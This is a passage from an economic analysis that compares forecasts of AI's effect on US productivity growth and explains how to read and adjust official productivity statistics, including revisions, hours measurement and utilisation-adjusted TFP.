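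Merali applies Acemoglu's framework to this trend and estimates that AI could raise American productivity by about 20 percent over ten years. If productivity here means output per hour, the gain is 1.8 percent a year. If it means TFP, which Acemoglu's formula measures, output per hour would eventually gain about 3 percentage points a year.

The estimate depends on the trend continuing. Ten successive 8 percent cuts would leave a task taking 43 percent of its original time, but the models in the experiment spanned only about three years. The gains were much smaller on tasks that required several software tools, although Merali gave participants only a simple chat window, so he probably understates what AI agents can do. The experiment also suggests a different kind of limit, because newer models produced better work on their own, but people using them did not hand in better work than people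 using older models.

In November 2025 Anthropic examined conversations with Claude and concluded that the models of the day could add 1.8 points a year to labour productivity growth and 1.1 points to TFP growth, according to BMO's *Is the U.S. Productivity Revival Sustainable?* (2026). The time saved on each task explains only part of the difference from Acemoglu's forecast, although *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, attributes all of it to that. The conversations implied a time saving of about 80 percent. Even on a generous reading, a saving of that size would raise Acemoglu's ten-year TFP gain only from 0.7 to about 4 percent, whereas 1.1 points a year comes to about 11 percent over the same period. The rest of the difference has to come from AI doing a much larger share of the exposed work.

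People also tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well, so an average over conversations is likely to overstate the savings. In January 2026 Anthropic reduced its estimate of the gain in labour productivity to between 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points a year. That is still several times the 0.1 to 0.3 points that most private forecasters expect, according to BMO.

The Congressional Budget Office's February 2026 baseline includes about 0.1 percentage points of TFP growth a year from generative AI, which is at the bottom of that range. This is practically the same as Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07, but it has more influence because it feeds into official projections of tax revenue and debt.

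### Three scenarios for 2030

A ten-year average does not show how growth changes within the decade. In September 2026 Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory published a model for Anthropic that follows the American economy month by month to the start of 2030. It divides workers into two groups. The first is managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers, who hold 62 percent of jobs and whose work AI can affect directly. The second is everyone else, such as electricians and drivers, whose work AI does not affect directly. When AI takes over a task, the displaced workers have to look for other jobs, often in the second group, and some are unemployed for a time.

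The core of the model is the same multiplication. In the middle scenario AI affects 30 percent of tasks, firms use it 40 percent of the times that someone performs one of those tasks, and it cuts the cost each time by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, which means a worker or machine gets 57 percent more done. With a labour share of 0.6,

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3 percent.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
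|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often firms use it on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain each time | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year (2.0% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

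GDP rises much more than TFP because automation requires more capital. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Capital earns 0.4 of income, so this adds about 5.5 percentage points to GDP, on top of the 3.1 from TFP. Higher unemployment slightly reduces the total. More than half of the GDP gain therefore comes from capital deepening, which depends on how readily investors supply the money. If they respond weakly, the GDP gain falls to 6.4 percent, and if capital is available without limit at an unchanged return, it rises to 10 percent. In the extreme scenario, the same two assumptions give gains of 21 and 43 percent.

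Korinek and colleagues start all three scenarios from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affected 14 percent of tasks and firms used it about a tenth of the times they could have. AI was therefore used for 1.4 percent (0.14 × 0.10) of the economy's work. If each use saved 30 to 45 percent, output per hour would be about half a percent higher, which is close to Jason Furman's estimate of AI's total contribution so far.

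From there the scenarios diverge slowly. Reach and use both follow S-shaped curves, and the model multiplies them together. Filling in the curves between 2026 and 2030 gives these shares of all work:

| Work done with AI | Mid-2026 | Start of 2028 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.4% | 2.2% | 4% |
| Substantial | 1.4% | 3.9% | 12% |
| Extreme | 1.4% | 7.5% | 30% |

The gain from each use also grows in the two faster scenarios, which widens the gap further. In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15.4 percent in the final year instead of 2.0 percent. The 2030 figure implies that GDP is only about 16 percent above its path without AI at the start of 2029, so half of the eventual gap opens in the last twelve months. Weak growth in 2026 or 2027 is therefore equally poor evidence for and against the extreme scenario.

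The scenarios use assumed inputs for 2030. They are not predictions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. The model leaves out recessions and financial crises, which could lower growth, and rapid progress in robotics, which could raise it. It also gives AI research a very small role.

### If AI does the research

In the extreme scenario, GDP is a third higher by 2030, but the economy's stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI. This is partly because the extra growth from research is small and takes decades to accumulate. In the model, research gets the same share of GDP with or without AI, so a 5 percent gain in GDP means 5 percent more research, which raises TFP growth from 1.00 to about 1.05 percent a year.

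The other reason is that new ideas are getting harder to find. Korinek and colleagues use estimates by Bloom and colleagues, which imply that 1 percent more research, kept up indefinitely, eventually yields 0.35 percent more ideas. Those ideas raise GDP, and with it the research budget, by another 0.35 percent. The second round of research produces 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.12 percent more ideas, and the third produces 0.04 percent. Because each round adds less than the one before, the whole series adds up to about 0.54 percent.

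The effect need not fade if AI systems do the research. Better algorithms get more work out of each chip, better designs make chips faster, and a richer economy can buy more of them. Suppose that together these raise research effort by 3 percent, rather than 1 percent, for every 1 percent increase in ideas. An initial 1 percent increase in research effort produces 0.35 percent more ideas, which then raise research effort by another 1.05 percent. Each round is larger than the one before, so growth keeps accelerating until something else runs short. With these numbers, growth accelerates if research effort rises by more than about 2.9 percent (1 / 0.35) for each 1 percent increase in ideas.

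The possibility that AI will speed up research is the main argument for growth far above any of the task-based forecasts. Aghion and Bunel's formula leaves this out, as they acknowledge, because it counts only the production of goods and services. They regard gains from adopting AI as temporary and gains from faster research as permanent. In Korinek and colleagues' model, new ideas do not improve AI itself, so the model cannot produce a runaway acceleration. They describe their research effects as "likely a lower bound".

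Nobody knows whether the economy meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring that condition, including the economy's own feedback, as work still to be done. The 0.35 figure comes from a period when people did the research, and may be a poor guide to research by machines. Work in laboratories and factories could also hold back acceleration. Aghion and Bunel mention GNoME, an AI system that proposed a huge number of new materials, each of which scientists still had to make and test.

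### When the slowest task sets the pace

The case against very fast growth starts with the work that AI does not speed up. The economist William Baumol observed that as some industries become more productive, their products get cheaper and a larger share of spending goes to industries where productivity hardly changes. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and concluded that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

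Suppose that producing a report takes an hour of drafting and an hour of checking, and that AI makes drafting ten times as fast but does not speed up checking. A report now takes 1.1 hours instead of 2, so output per hour rises by a factor of 1.82. Even if drafting took no time, output per hour would only double.

That example assumes that every report needs exactly one draft and one check. In practice firms can adjust, perhaps by writing several drafts and checking each one less closely. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far they do. If σ is 0.5 and drafting becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to checking, firms use about 5 percent more drafting relative to checking. When the two tasks start with equal shares of cost, workers can move freely between them, and drafting becomes a times as fast, output per hour is multiplied by

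[½ × a^(σ − 1) + ½]^(1 / (σ − 1))

or by the square root of a when σ is exactly 1.

| Output per hour is multiplied by | Drafting 10% faster | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 1.05 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.05 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| σ = 1 | 1.05 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| σ = 2 | 1.05 | 5.5 | 50 | no limit |

The first column shows why Acemoglu, and Aghion and Bunel, can ignore σ. For small savings, Hulten's theorem gives the right answer whatever the value of σ. For large savings, σ matters a great deal. At 0.5, a tenfold speed-up cuts drafting's share of total cost from a half to about a quarter, and the next tenfold speed-up raises output per hour by only 43 percent, because there is so little drafting cost left to save. Speeding up both tasks tenfold raises output tenfold. When σ is below 1, the gain therefore depends mainly on how many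 tasks AI can do, rather than on how much better it gets at the same ones.

Korinek and colleagues set the most important number in the argument at 0.5, based on a value that traces back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. This number is also one of the least certain, since other published estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume an even lower value. They use "weak links", tasks that hold back the rest, to explain American growth since 1950. In their account, replacing a worker with a machine brings no gain by itself, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machines improve faster than people do. They calculate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, there would have been almost no TFP growth between then and 2023, even though existing machines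 would have kept improving.

Projecting the same process forward, they find that growth eventually accelerates to at least 5 percent a year, but very slowly. Output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19 percent higher by 2060. They tried one version in which machines eventually do everything and growth explodes, one in which people keep a few tasks forever, and one in between, and all three give nearly the same results for the first 75 years.

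These figures come from a January 2026 draft with a warning that the numbers will change, and some already have. In January, Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines' productivity grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people's, and in March they lowered this to 3 points. They asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call heroic. A more basic problem is that the projected pace is based on seventy years in which machines took over tasks one at a time. A technology that can learn many kinds of office work at once might automate tasks much faster.

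Jones accepts that it could. In another simulation in the same paper, AI spreads the pace of progress in computer chips to the whole economy, and growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), written after a talk by Jones, argues that this is still too low and predicts at least 30 percent, mainly because it predicts earlier automation. The essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces most of the wider disagreement to weak links.

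Most of the optimists can accept that weak links exist. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Korinek have a model with bottlenecks in which growth can still explode if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough, according to a summary by Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) in *Bridging Distant Ideas*. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly argues that growth will speed up only when machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Until then, people must still do tasks such as deciding which hypothesis a computer should test. The disagreement is therefore about how quickly the last tasks will be automated, which matters most in research on AI. If a laboratory's tasks cannot substitute for one another, and AI does 90 percent of the work while people do the rest at their old speed, the laboratory can be at most ten times as productive.

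The weak-link argument looks stronger for the next few years. Much of the work that AI does not affect is physical, and even the extreme scenario leaves 70 percent of all work to be done without AI in 2030. Over several decades, the argument is a much weaker reason to rule out surprisingly fast growth, because the tasks that AI does not affect limit growth only while they remain.

### What each forecast implies for the late 2020s

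The table below converts each forecast into growth of output per hour so that it can be compared with official data. It adds the forecast's extra growth to a baseline of 1.5 percent a year, first dividing by 0.6 if the forecast gives only TFP gains. For the three scenarios, it uses their final year, 2029, and assumes that the nonfarm business sector gains as much as the whole economy.

| Forecast | Extra growth (points a year) | Output per hour (% a year) |
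|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Jones and Tonetti, main projection | under 0.2 | under 1.7 |
| Congressional Budget Office | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's usage estimate, as reduced | 1.0 to 1.2 | 2.5 to 2.7 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Merali, read as output per hour | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 3.4 | 4.9 |
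| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 13.4 | 15 |

The last two rows are slightly too low, because rising unemployment in those scenarios also cuts the number of people working.

Growth figures alone will never show which of the first four forecasts is right, because the forecasts differ by 0.3 points, less than the uncertainty about the baseline. Growth has averaged 2.2 percent since 2019, already higher than any of the four implies, and if Furman is right, most of the excess has little to do with AI. The same rate in 2029 would therefore not refute Acemoglu's forecast, since whatever has raised growth in recent years might still be raising it. Growth of 1.6 percent would count against the forecasts of 2.5 percent or more, unless other sources of growth had also weakened. Growth of 5 percent a year for two or three years, without a slump beforehand, would make the low forecasts very hard to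 defend.

Evidence on the inputs should arrive sooner. By the start of 2028 AI would be doing about 2 percent of all work in the modest scenario, 4 percent in the substantial one and 7 or 8 percent in the extreme one. Surveys can't yet measure that share precisely, but they should be able to distinguish 2 percent from 8 percent.

Unemployment and labour's share of income provide another test. In the modest scenario, unemployment among people from cognitive occupations is still 2.9 percent in 2030. It rises to 4.5 percent in the substantial scenario and 17.9 percent in the extreme one. Labour's share of income, which starts at 60 percent in the model, falls to 59, 56 and 45 percent respectively.

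In all three scenarios the savings on tasks explain nearly all of the rise in TFP, so if TFP grew much faster than the measured savings and the spread of AI could account for, faster progress in research would be one possible cause. If the tasks that AI cannot do are limiting what the rest can add to output, pay for them should rise. In the substantial scenario, wages outside the cognitive occupations are 6 percent higher by 2030 than they would have been without AI, and in the extreme scenario they are 34 percent higher.

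## Reading a productivity release

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) raised its estimate of annualised productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 from 3.6 to 4.9 percent. The new figure matched the rate that Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario implies for 2029, but the scenario's rate covers a whole year. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity grew by only 2.4 percent, according to Reuters. Anyone checking a forecast against official data needs to know whether a headline figure is an annualised quarterly rate or growth over a full year, and how much it may still be revised.

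### From GDP to output per hour

BLS cannot estimate productivity until another agency, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), has estimated GDP. BEA published its first GDP figure for the third quarter on 29 October, and BLS published its first productivity figure a week later, five weeks after the quarter ended. BEA revised GDP on 25 November, and BLS revised productivity on 8 December, ten weeks after the quarter ended. BEA also revises its figures for several earlier years each September, and its 2026 update went back to 2021.

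The nonfarm business line is the one to read. The release also has a business line that includes farms and can swing more from quarter to quarter. In the November release, business productivity grew at an annualised 4.1 percent, half a point more than nonfarm business, but both grew 2.1 percent over four quarters. The manufacturing line moved the other way in December, when BLS revised it from a gain of 0.3 percent to a fall of 0.5 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Jumps 4.9% in Third Quarter 2026* (2026). BLS calculates quarterly manufacturing output from the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production instead of GDP, so the manufacturing and nonfarm business lines are not directly comparable.

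In the November release, nonfarm output grew by 3.7 percent and hours by 0.1 percent, so productivity grew by 3.6 percent. Hours have barely grown for several years. Over the latest four quarters they rose by 0.2 percent, while output grew by 2.3 percent. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job-advertising site Indeed, sees "an emerging structural shift" in this pattern. The figures in the release are not enough to confirm that, because better technology, more equipment or harder work could each produce them. With hours so flat, nearly any error in measured output becomes an error in measured productivity.

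The four-quarter rate is roughly the average of the last four annualised rates, which were 1.2, 1.4, 2.1 and 4.9 percent and average 2.4. A revision to the latest annualised rate therefore changes the four-quarter rate by about one-fourth as much, so the 1.3-point revision in December raised it by 0.3 points.

Another reason to prefer the four-quarter rate is that it compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, which largely avoids any seasonal pattern left in the adjusted data. Since the start of 2024, annualised quarterly growth has averaged 0.8 percent in first quarters and 4.3 percent in third quarters, though three years are too few to show that the seasonal adjustment is failing.

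### Revisions to GDP

The December revision to productivity growth came almost entirely from GDP. BEA had raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. If the whole GDP revision fell within the nonfarm business sector, which is about 76 percent of GDP, the sector's output growth would rise by 0.9 / 0.76, or 1.2 percentage points. That is close to the 1.3-point upward revision to productivity growth.

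Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the stronger GDP figure to consumer spending, software and investment in AI. But IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reports, citing BEA, that the revision to software investment came mainly from new data on software prices. Suppose firms spend 3 percent more on software and statisticians think its price has risen by 2 percent, so they record 1 percent more software. If the price turns out not to have changed, they raise that to 3 percent, although the spending figure is the same. Such a revision may well be correct, but it is weak evidence that people using AI were getting more done.

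BEA's first and second estimates of GDP growth differed by an average of half a point, regardless of direction, between 1999 and 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026). By the same division, that corresponds to about 0.7 points of productivity growth. The November revision was nearly twice the average, and President Trump called the earlier figure "fake" and demanded an investigation, without offering evidence of manipulation. There have also been large revisions in the other direction. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* lowered estimated growth for that quarter from 1.4 to 0.7 percent. BLS then cut its productivity figure from 2.8 to 1.8 percent, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*.

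The September updates can matter as much. BLS put productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4 percent in both its August and September releases. In November, after BEA's update, it raised the figure to 2.1 percent without changing its estimate of hours. The same update raised estimated growth from 2.1 to 2.3 percent for 2025 and from 3.0 to 3.2 percent for 2024.

The update raised the level of productivity in mid-2026 by about 0.75 percent. Spread over the six and a half years since the end of 2019, that adds more than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth, and the average for the period rose from 2.1 to 2.2 percent. The average since 1947 also rose from 2.1 to 2.2 percent, but mostly because of rounding, since the same revision spread over 79 years adds only a hundredth of a point a year.

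BLS revised one figure in the release sharply in the opposite direction, lowering its estimate of 2025 productivity growth at non-financial corporations from 2.9 to 2.1 percent. Statisticians calculate these companies' output from the incomes it generates, so the estimate offers a partial check on the headline figure, though it covers only about half of GDP. It previously suggested that productivity was growing faster than the headline rate, but now suggests slightly slower growth.

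For four recent quarters, BLS's first and latest estimates compare as follows.

| Quarter | Annualised, first estimate (%) | Annualised, latest | Four-quarter, first estimate | Four-quarter, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Fourth, 2025 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Second, 2026 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Third, 2026 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Revisions changed the annualised rate by an average of 1.0 percentage point and the four-quarter rate by 0.4. The sample is only four quarters, and the latest will be revised again. Still, 0.4 points is half the 0.8-point gain that would distinguish an AI boom from the growth of the 2010s.

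The third quarter of 2025 is the oddest case because its annualised rate fell while its four-quarter rate rose by 0.8 points. BLS had also revised the earlier quarters, and some of that revision probably came from its count of hours.

### Revisions to hours

BLS takes most of its hours data from a monthly survey that asks employers how many jobs they have and how many hours they pay for. It subtracts paid leave and adds off-the-clock work, which it estimates from a survey of households. It also uses the household survey for the hours of the self-employed.

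The employer survey covers only a sample, so once a year BLS checks it against the tax records that nearly all employers file for unemployment insurance and makes a correction called a benchmark. If the benchmark removes 1 percent of jobs, and hours fall in proportion, measured productivity rises by about 1 percent with no change in output. In February 2026 BLS cut its estimate of job growth during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The 403,000 jobs removed were about a quarter of a percent of American employment, enough to add roughly a quarter of a point to that year's productivity growth.

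Each February, BLS benchmarks its job count for the previous March against tax records, so it will not have benchmarked counts from both before and after the third quarter of 2026 until February 2028.

Some workers do not appear in the tax records, including many immigrants who work without legal permission. The household survey can also undercount workers, because BLS scales it up using official population estimates, which understated immigration in the early 2020s. GDP can include what uncounted workers produce even when their hours are missing.

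If the uncounted share of hours were constant, BLS would overstate the level of productivity but not its growth rate. If that share rose from 2 to 3 percent of all hours in a year, BLS would overstate productivity growth by about one percentage point. Immigration has since fallen sharply. If uncounted workers are leaving, output falls but recorded hours do not, so BLS now understates productivity growth. Nobody measures the uncounted share well enough to correct for it.

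### The spike of 2020

A sudden change in the mix of workers can make productivity figures misleading, even when hours are counted perfectly. investingLive's *US Q3 prelim nonfarm productivity +4.9% vs +5.6% expected* (2020) reports that American productivity grew at an annualised rate of 10.6 percent in the second quarter of 2020, as the pandemic closed much of the economy. Employers had sent home many low-paid workers, often in restaurants and shops, which raised average output per hour among those still working.

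A sudden reopening distorted the next quarter's figures. Output grew at an annualised 43.4 percent and hours at 37.1 percent, according to investingLive's *US nonfarm productivity for 3Q (F) +4.6% vs. +4.9% estimate* (2020). Subtracting hours growth from output growth usually approximates productivity growth, but at such high rates it overstates it, giving 6.3 percent. The correct calculation is 1.434 / 1.371 − 1, or 4.6 percent.

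Hourly pay is a rough indicator of such shifts. It fell at an annualised 2.3 percent in that quarter, as returning low-paid workers lowered the average. In the third quarter of 2026 hourly pay rose by 2.9 percent and hours by 0.1 percent, with no sign of a similar upheaval. A four-quarter rate does not remove a shock as large as that of 2020, because the distortion can last for more than a year. An average from the end of 2019 is less distorted, because it starts before the closures and ends long after most people had gone back to work.

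### Did productivity grow by 2.7 percent in 2025?

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who has bet on faster growth in the 2020s, wrote in the *Financial Times* that American productivity had grown by roughly 2.7 percent in 2025, almost double the 1.4 percent he gave as the previous decade's average. He argued that the benefits of AI were starting to show. He relied on the new payroll benchmark, which had lowered the count of jobs, and on strong GDP growth, including 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter.

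BEA had not yet published a figure for that quarter. Its first estimate was 1.4 percent and its second was 0.7 percent, and by November 2026 it had reduced the figure to 0.2 percent. BLS published its first estimate of productivity in March.

| Release | Fourth quarter of 2025, annualised (%) | 2025 average over 2024 average | Fourth quarter of 2024 to fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
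| September 2026 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| November 2026 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

The March release seemed to confirm Brynjolfsson's estimate, with productivity growing 2.8 percent from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025. But CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* used the same data to report a 2.2 percent rise in the annual average. Both are correct measures of productivity growth in 2025.

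Growth in the annual average differs from growth between fourth quarters because the annual average depends on when in the year productivity changes. Suppose productivity stays at 100 from the start of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025, then jumps to 102 in the fourth. It has grown by 2 percent from fourth quarter to fourth quarter, but the 2025 average is only 100.5, a rise of 0.5 percent. If productivity then stays at 102, the 2026 average will rise by about 1.5 percent, even though productivity doesn't grow during 2026. Comparing fourth quarters shows more accurately when a change happened, while an annual average is less sensitive to one bad quarter.

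The two measures have since moved closer together. BEA's September update raised output early in 2025 and lowered growth later in the year, which increased the annual average and reduced growth from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025. Both are now below 2.7 percent.

A more serious objection to Brynjolfsson's argument is that productivity grew faster in 2024 than in 2025. Annual average productivity rose by 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025. From fourth quarter to fourth quarter, growth was 2.6 percent in 2024 and 2.4 percent in 2025. If AI started to lift productivity in 2025, other sources of growth must have weakened by at least as much. Jason Furman also estimates that AI accounts for little of the recent growth.

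Brynjolfsson's broader point is better supported than his number. Every official estimate for 2025, on either measure, is well above the 1.5 percent average of 2007–19. He also warned at the time that confirming a new trend would take several more periods of strong growth. But he described a near doubling, and growth rose by just over half, from 1.5 to 2.3 or 2.4 percent.

The 2.7 percent figure can also refer to a different period. In January 2026, Haver Analytics' *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* put productivity growth at 2.7 percent a year since the beginning of 2023. Productivity fell in 2022, so this average includes some recovery.

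### A new count of hours in Britain

In November 2026, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) changed how it measures hours worked in Britain, which improved the country's measured productivity since the pandemic. The ONS had relied on the Labour Force Survey of households. Its new "component-based" method gives a lower estimate of hours, while the measure of output stays the same.

*Q3 2026*, by McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, reports that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 8.8 percent above its 2019 average by the new method and 3.4 percent above by the old one. Over about seven years, that is growth of 1.2 percent a year by the new method and 0.5 percent by the old. Output rose by 7.9 percent under both methods, so the old method implies that hours worked rose by a little over 4 percent, and the new one that they fell by almost 1 percent.

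The ONS has recalculated its figures back to 1997, so analysts can compare past and present on the same basis. Mixing old and new figures would be a serious mistake. The new figure for the third quarter is 5 percent higher than the old one for the same quarter, so comparing them would show a rise that is due only to the recalculation.

In the new figures, output per hour was 4.1 percent higher than a year earlier in the third quarter of 2025 but only 1.6 percent higher in the fourth, although it did not fall between the two quarters. This is possible only if output per hour jumped by about 2.6 percent in the fourth quarter of 2024. Output per worker hardly changed in that quarter, so average hours per worker must have fallen by about 2.5 percent in three months. A drop that large looks more like a problem with the data than a change in how people worked. Output per worker, which does not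 depend on the hours data, was 5.6 percent above its 2019 average in the third quarter of 2026, a rise of 0.8 percent a year.

British output per hour rose by 1.3 percent in the latest quarter and by 2.5 percent over the year, with output up 2.0 percent and hours down 0.5 percent. Unlike American statisticians, British statisticians do not annualise the quarterly figure. Annualised, it is 5.3 percent, compared with 4.9 percent in the United States. The year-on-year rates, 2.5 percent in Britain and 2.4 percent in the United States, are easier to compare, although the British figure covers the whole economy.

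Output readings for the euro area and Japan are weaker. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles cite OECD data showing that GDP did not grow in Italy or Japan in the third quarter and fell in France. With output flat, output per hour can rise only if hours fall, which is possible in an ageing country such as Japan but would not suggest a boom. In the same comparison, American GDP grew 0.8 percent, barely more than Britain's 0.7 percent, but BEA's November revision later raised the American figure to 1.1 percent.

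### A procedure for the next release

1. Find the four-quarter rate for nonfarm business, and check how much of it came from output and how much from hours. For the third quarter of 2026 it is 2.4 percent, about 0.9 points above the average for 2007–19.

2. Wait for the second release, ten weeks after the quarter ends, before comparing the figure with a forecast. Even then, treat a change of less than half a point as too small to interpret.

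3. If hours or hourly pay moved abruptly, suspect a change in who was working. An average from the end of 2019 is then safer than any one-year rate.

4. Download the whole series again after the payroll benchmark in February and the GDP update in September. Recalculate the baseline from the same file, because a new growth rate measured against an old baseline can create a gain or hide one.

5. For another country, look for changes of method first, and convert its quarterly rate to the same basis as the American one.

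## Separating technology from investment, utilisation and hours

Labour productivity growth of 2.4 percent in a year could come from better technology, more equipment, harder work, or overstaffed firms that stopped hiring. Growth accounting separates some of these causes. For the United States since 2022, the estimated contribution of technology depends heavily on how much more intensively firms have used their workers and machines, which nobody measures directly.

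### The rise in the official accounts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) provides annual accounts for the private nonfarm business sector up to 2025. Its earlier table, *Productivity, output, and inputs*, has figures for 2023, from which capital deepening can be calculated as the remainder.

| Contribution (points a year) | 2007–19 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Average, 2023–25 |
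|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital deepening | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Labour composition | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| TFP | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Growth of output per hour (%) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

Output per hour grew 0.9 percentage points a year faster in 2023–25 than in 2007–19, and TFP accounts for about 0.6 points of that. If these figures are taken at face value, most of the acceleration came from better ways of producing things. Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

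Capital deepening contributed another 0.2 points, although capital grew only slightly faster than before, by 2.7 percent in each of the three years compared with 2.4 percent a year in 2007–19. Hours grew by 1.0 percent in 2023 but fell by 0.1 percent in 2024, so the same growth in capital was spread over fewer hours and the contribution of capital deepening nearly doubled.

The mix of capital changed more than the total. The stock of software grew by 10.6 percent a year in 2019–24, up from 7.3 percent in 2007–19, while growth in non-IT equipment slowed from 1.8 to 0.4 percent. The stock of computers grew by 6.1 percent a year, far below the 28.6 percent of the 1990s.

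The 2025 figures may miss part of the AI hardware boom. Until the detailed data arrive, the Bureau of Labor Statistics works with six broad types of asset instead of 90, which puts servers in the same category as trucks and machine tools. Servers lose value quickly, so they have to earn more each year per dollar of cost. A shift towards servers should therefore raise capital input by more than the broad category shows, so some of what now counts as TFP may later turn out to be capital deepening.

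TFP estimates also change when output or hours are revised. In December 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of 2024 TFP growth in the wider private business sector from 1.3 to 1.5 percent, and by March 2026 the estimate had reached 1.6 percent. The bureau's TFP accounts predate the upward GDP revision of September 2026, so TFP growth for 2024 and 2025 will probably rise again.

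### Adjusting for how hard people and machines work

Suppose a restaurant with four waiters serves 20 customers on a quiet evening and 40 on a busy one. Hours and equipment are the same on both evenings, so growth accounting attributes the doubling of output to TFP, although the restaurant has no new technology.

John Fernald tries to remove this effect in his quarterly series for the American business sector. In *A quarterly, utilization-adjusted series on total factor productivity*, Fernald (2012) used a method he had developed with Susanto Basu and Miles Kimball to estimate unrecorded effort from the length of the working week. When orders rise, a firm that wants to keep its costs down will lengthen shifts, ask staff to work faster and run its machines for more of the day. Statisticians record only the longer shifts. If the three changes usually happen together, the length of shifts can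 be used to estimate the other two.

In simplified form, the calculation is

utilisation growth = sum over industries of (industry's weight × β × growth of hours per worker relative to trend)

adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − utilisation growth

β is the percentage by which utilisation, meaning worker effort and machine time, usually rises when hours per worker rise by 1 percent. Economists estimate it from past swings in demand. If β were 1.5 and hours per worker rose 0.4 percent above trend, utilisation would rise by 0.6 percent. If TFP grew 1.0 percent, technology would therefore have grown 0.4 percent.

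The method assumes that β stays the same over time and that hours per worker change because demand changes. AI could upset both assumptions. If a firm gives its programmers AI tools and lets them take on more work instead of hiring, they may work longer weeks. Fernald's method would count this as harder work and subtract some technical progress from its estimate. If employees instead chose shorter weeks, the method would wrongly treat the change as slack and overstate technical progress. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*, the quarterly series also does not correct for weak competition or the movement of resources between firms, because the data are too limited.

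The adjustment removes most of the acceleration in TFP. Li (2026) estimates in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* that output per hour in the business sector grew by 2.5 percent a year from the first quarter of 2023 to the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.5 percent in 2005–22. Capital deepening and utilisation together contributed 1.3 points of this growth, nearly twice as much as in the earlier period. Adjusted TFP grew by 0.7 percent a year, only 0.2 points more than in 2005–22, compared with 2 percent a year during the computer boom of 1996–2004.

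*Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026) reports higher growth from a later version of the same series. Its ten-year averages include the recent period, so the last column below excludes that period to give a rough figure for the years before 2023.

| Growth (% a year) | Last ten years | Since early 2023 | Implied for the years before 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
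| Output per hour | 2.15 | 2.85 | 1.7 |
| TFP | 1.09 | 1.58 | 0.8 |
| TFP adjusted for utilisation | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.1 |

Growth in output per hour rose by 1.1 percentage points, and growth in adjusted TFP rose by about 0.1. Utilisation, the difference between the two TFP rows, has added roughly 0.4 points a year since 2023, after subtracting about 0.3 points a year before. These effects nearly cancel out over the whole decade. This looks like a recovery to a normal pace of work, which would stop adding to growth once complete.

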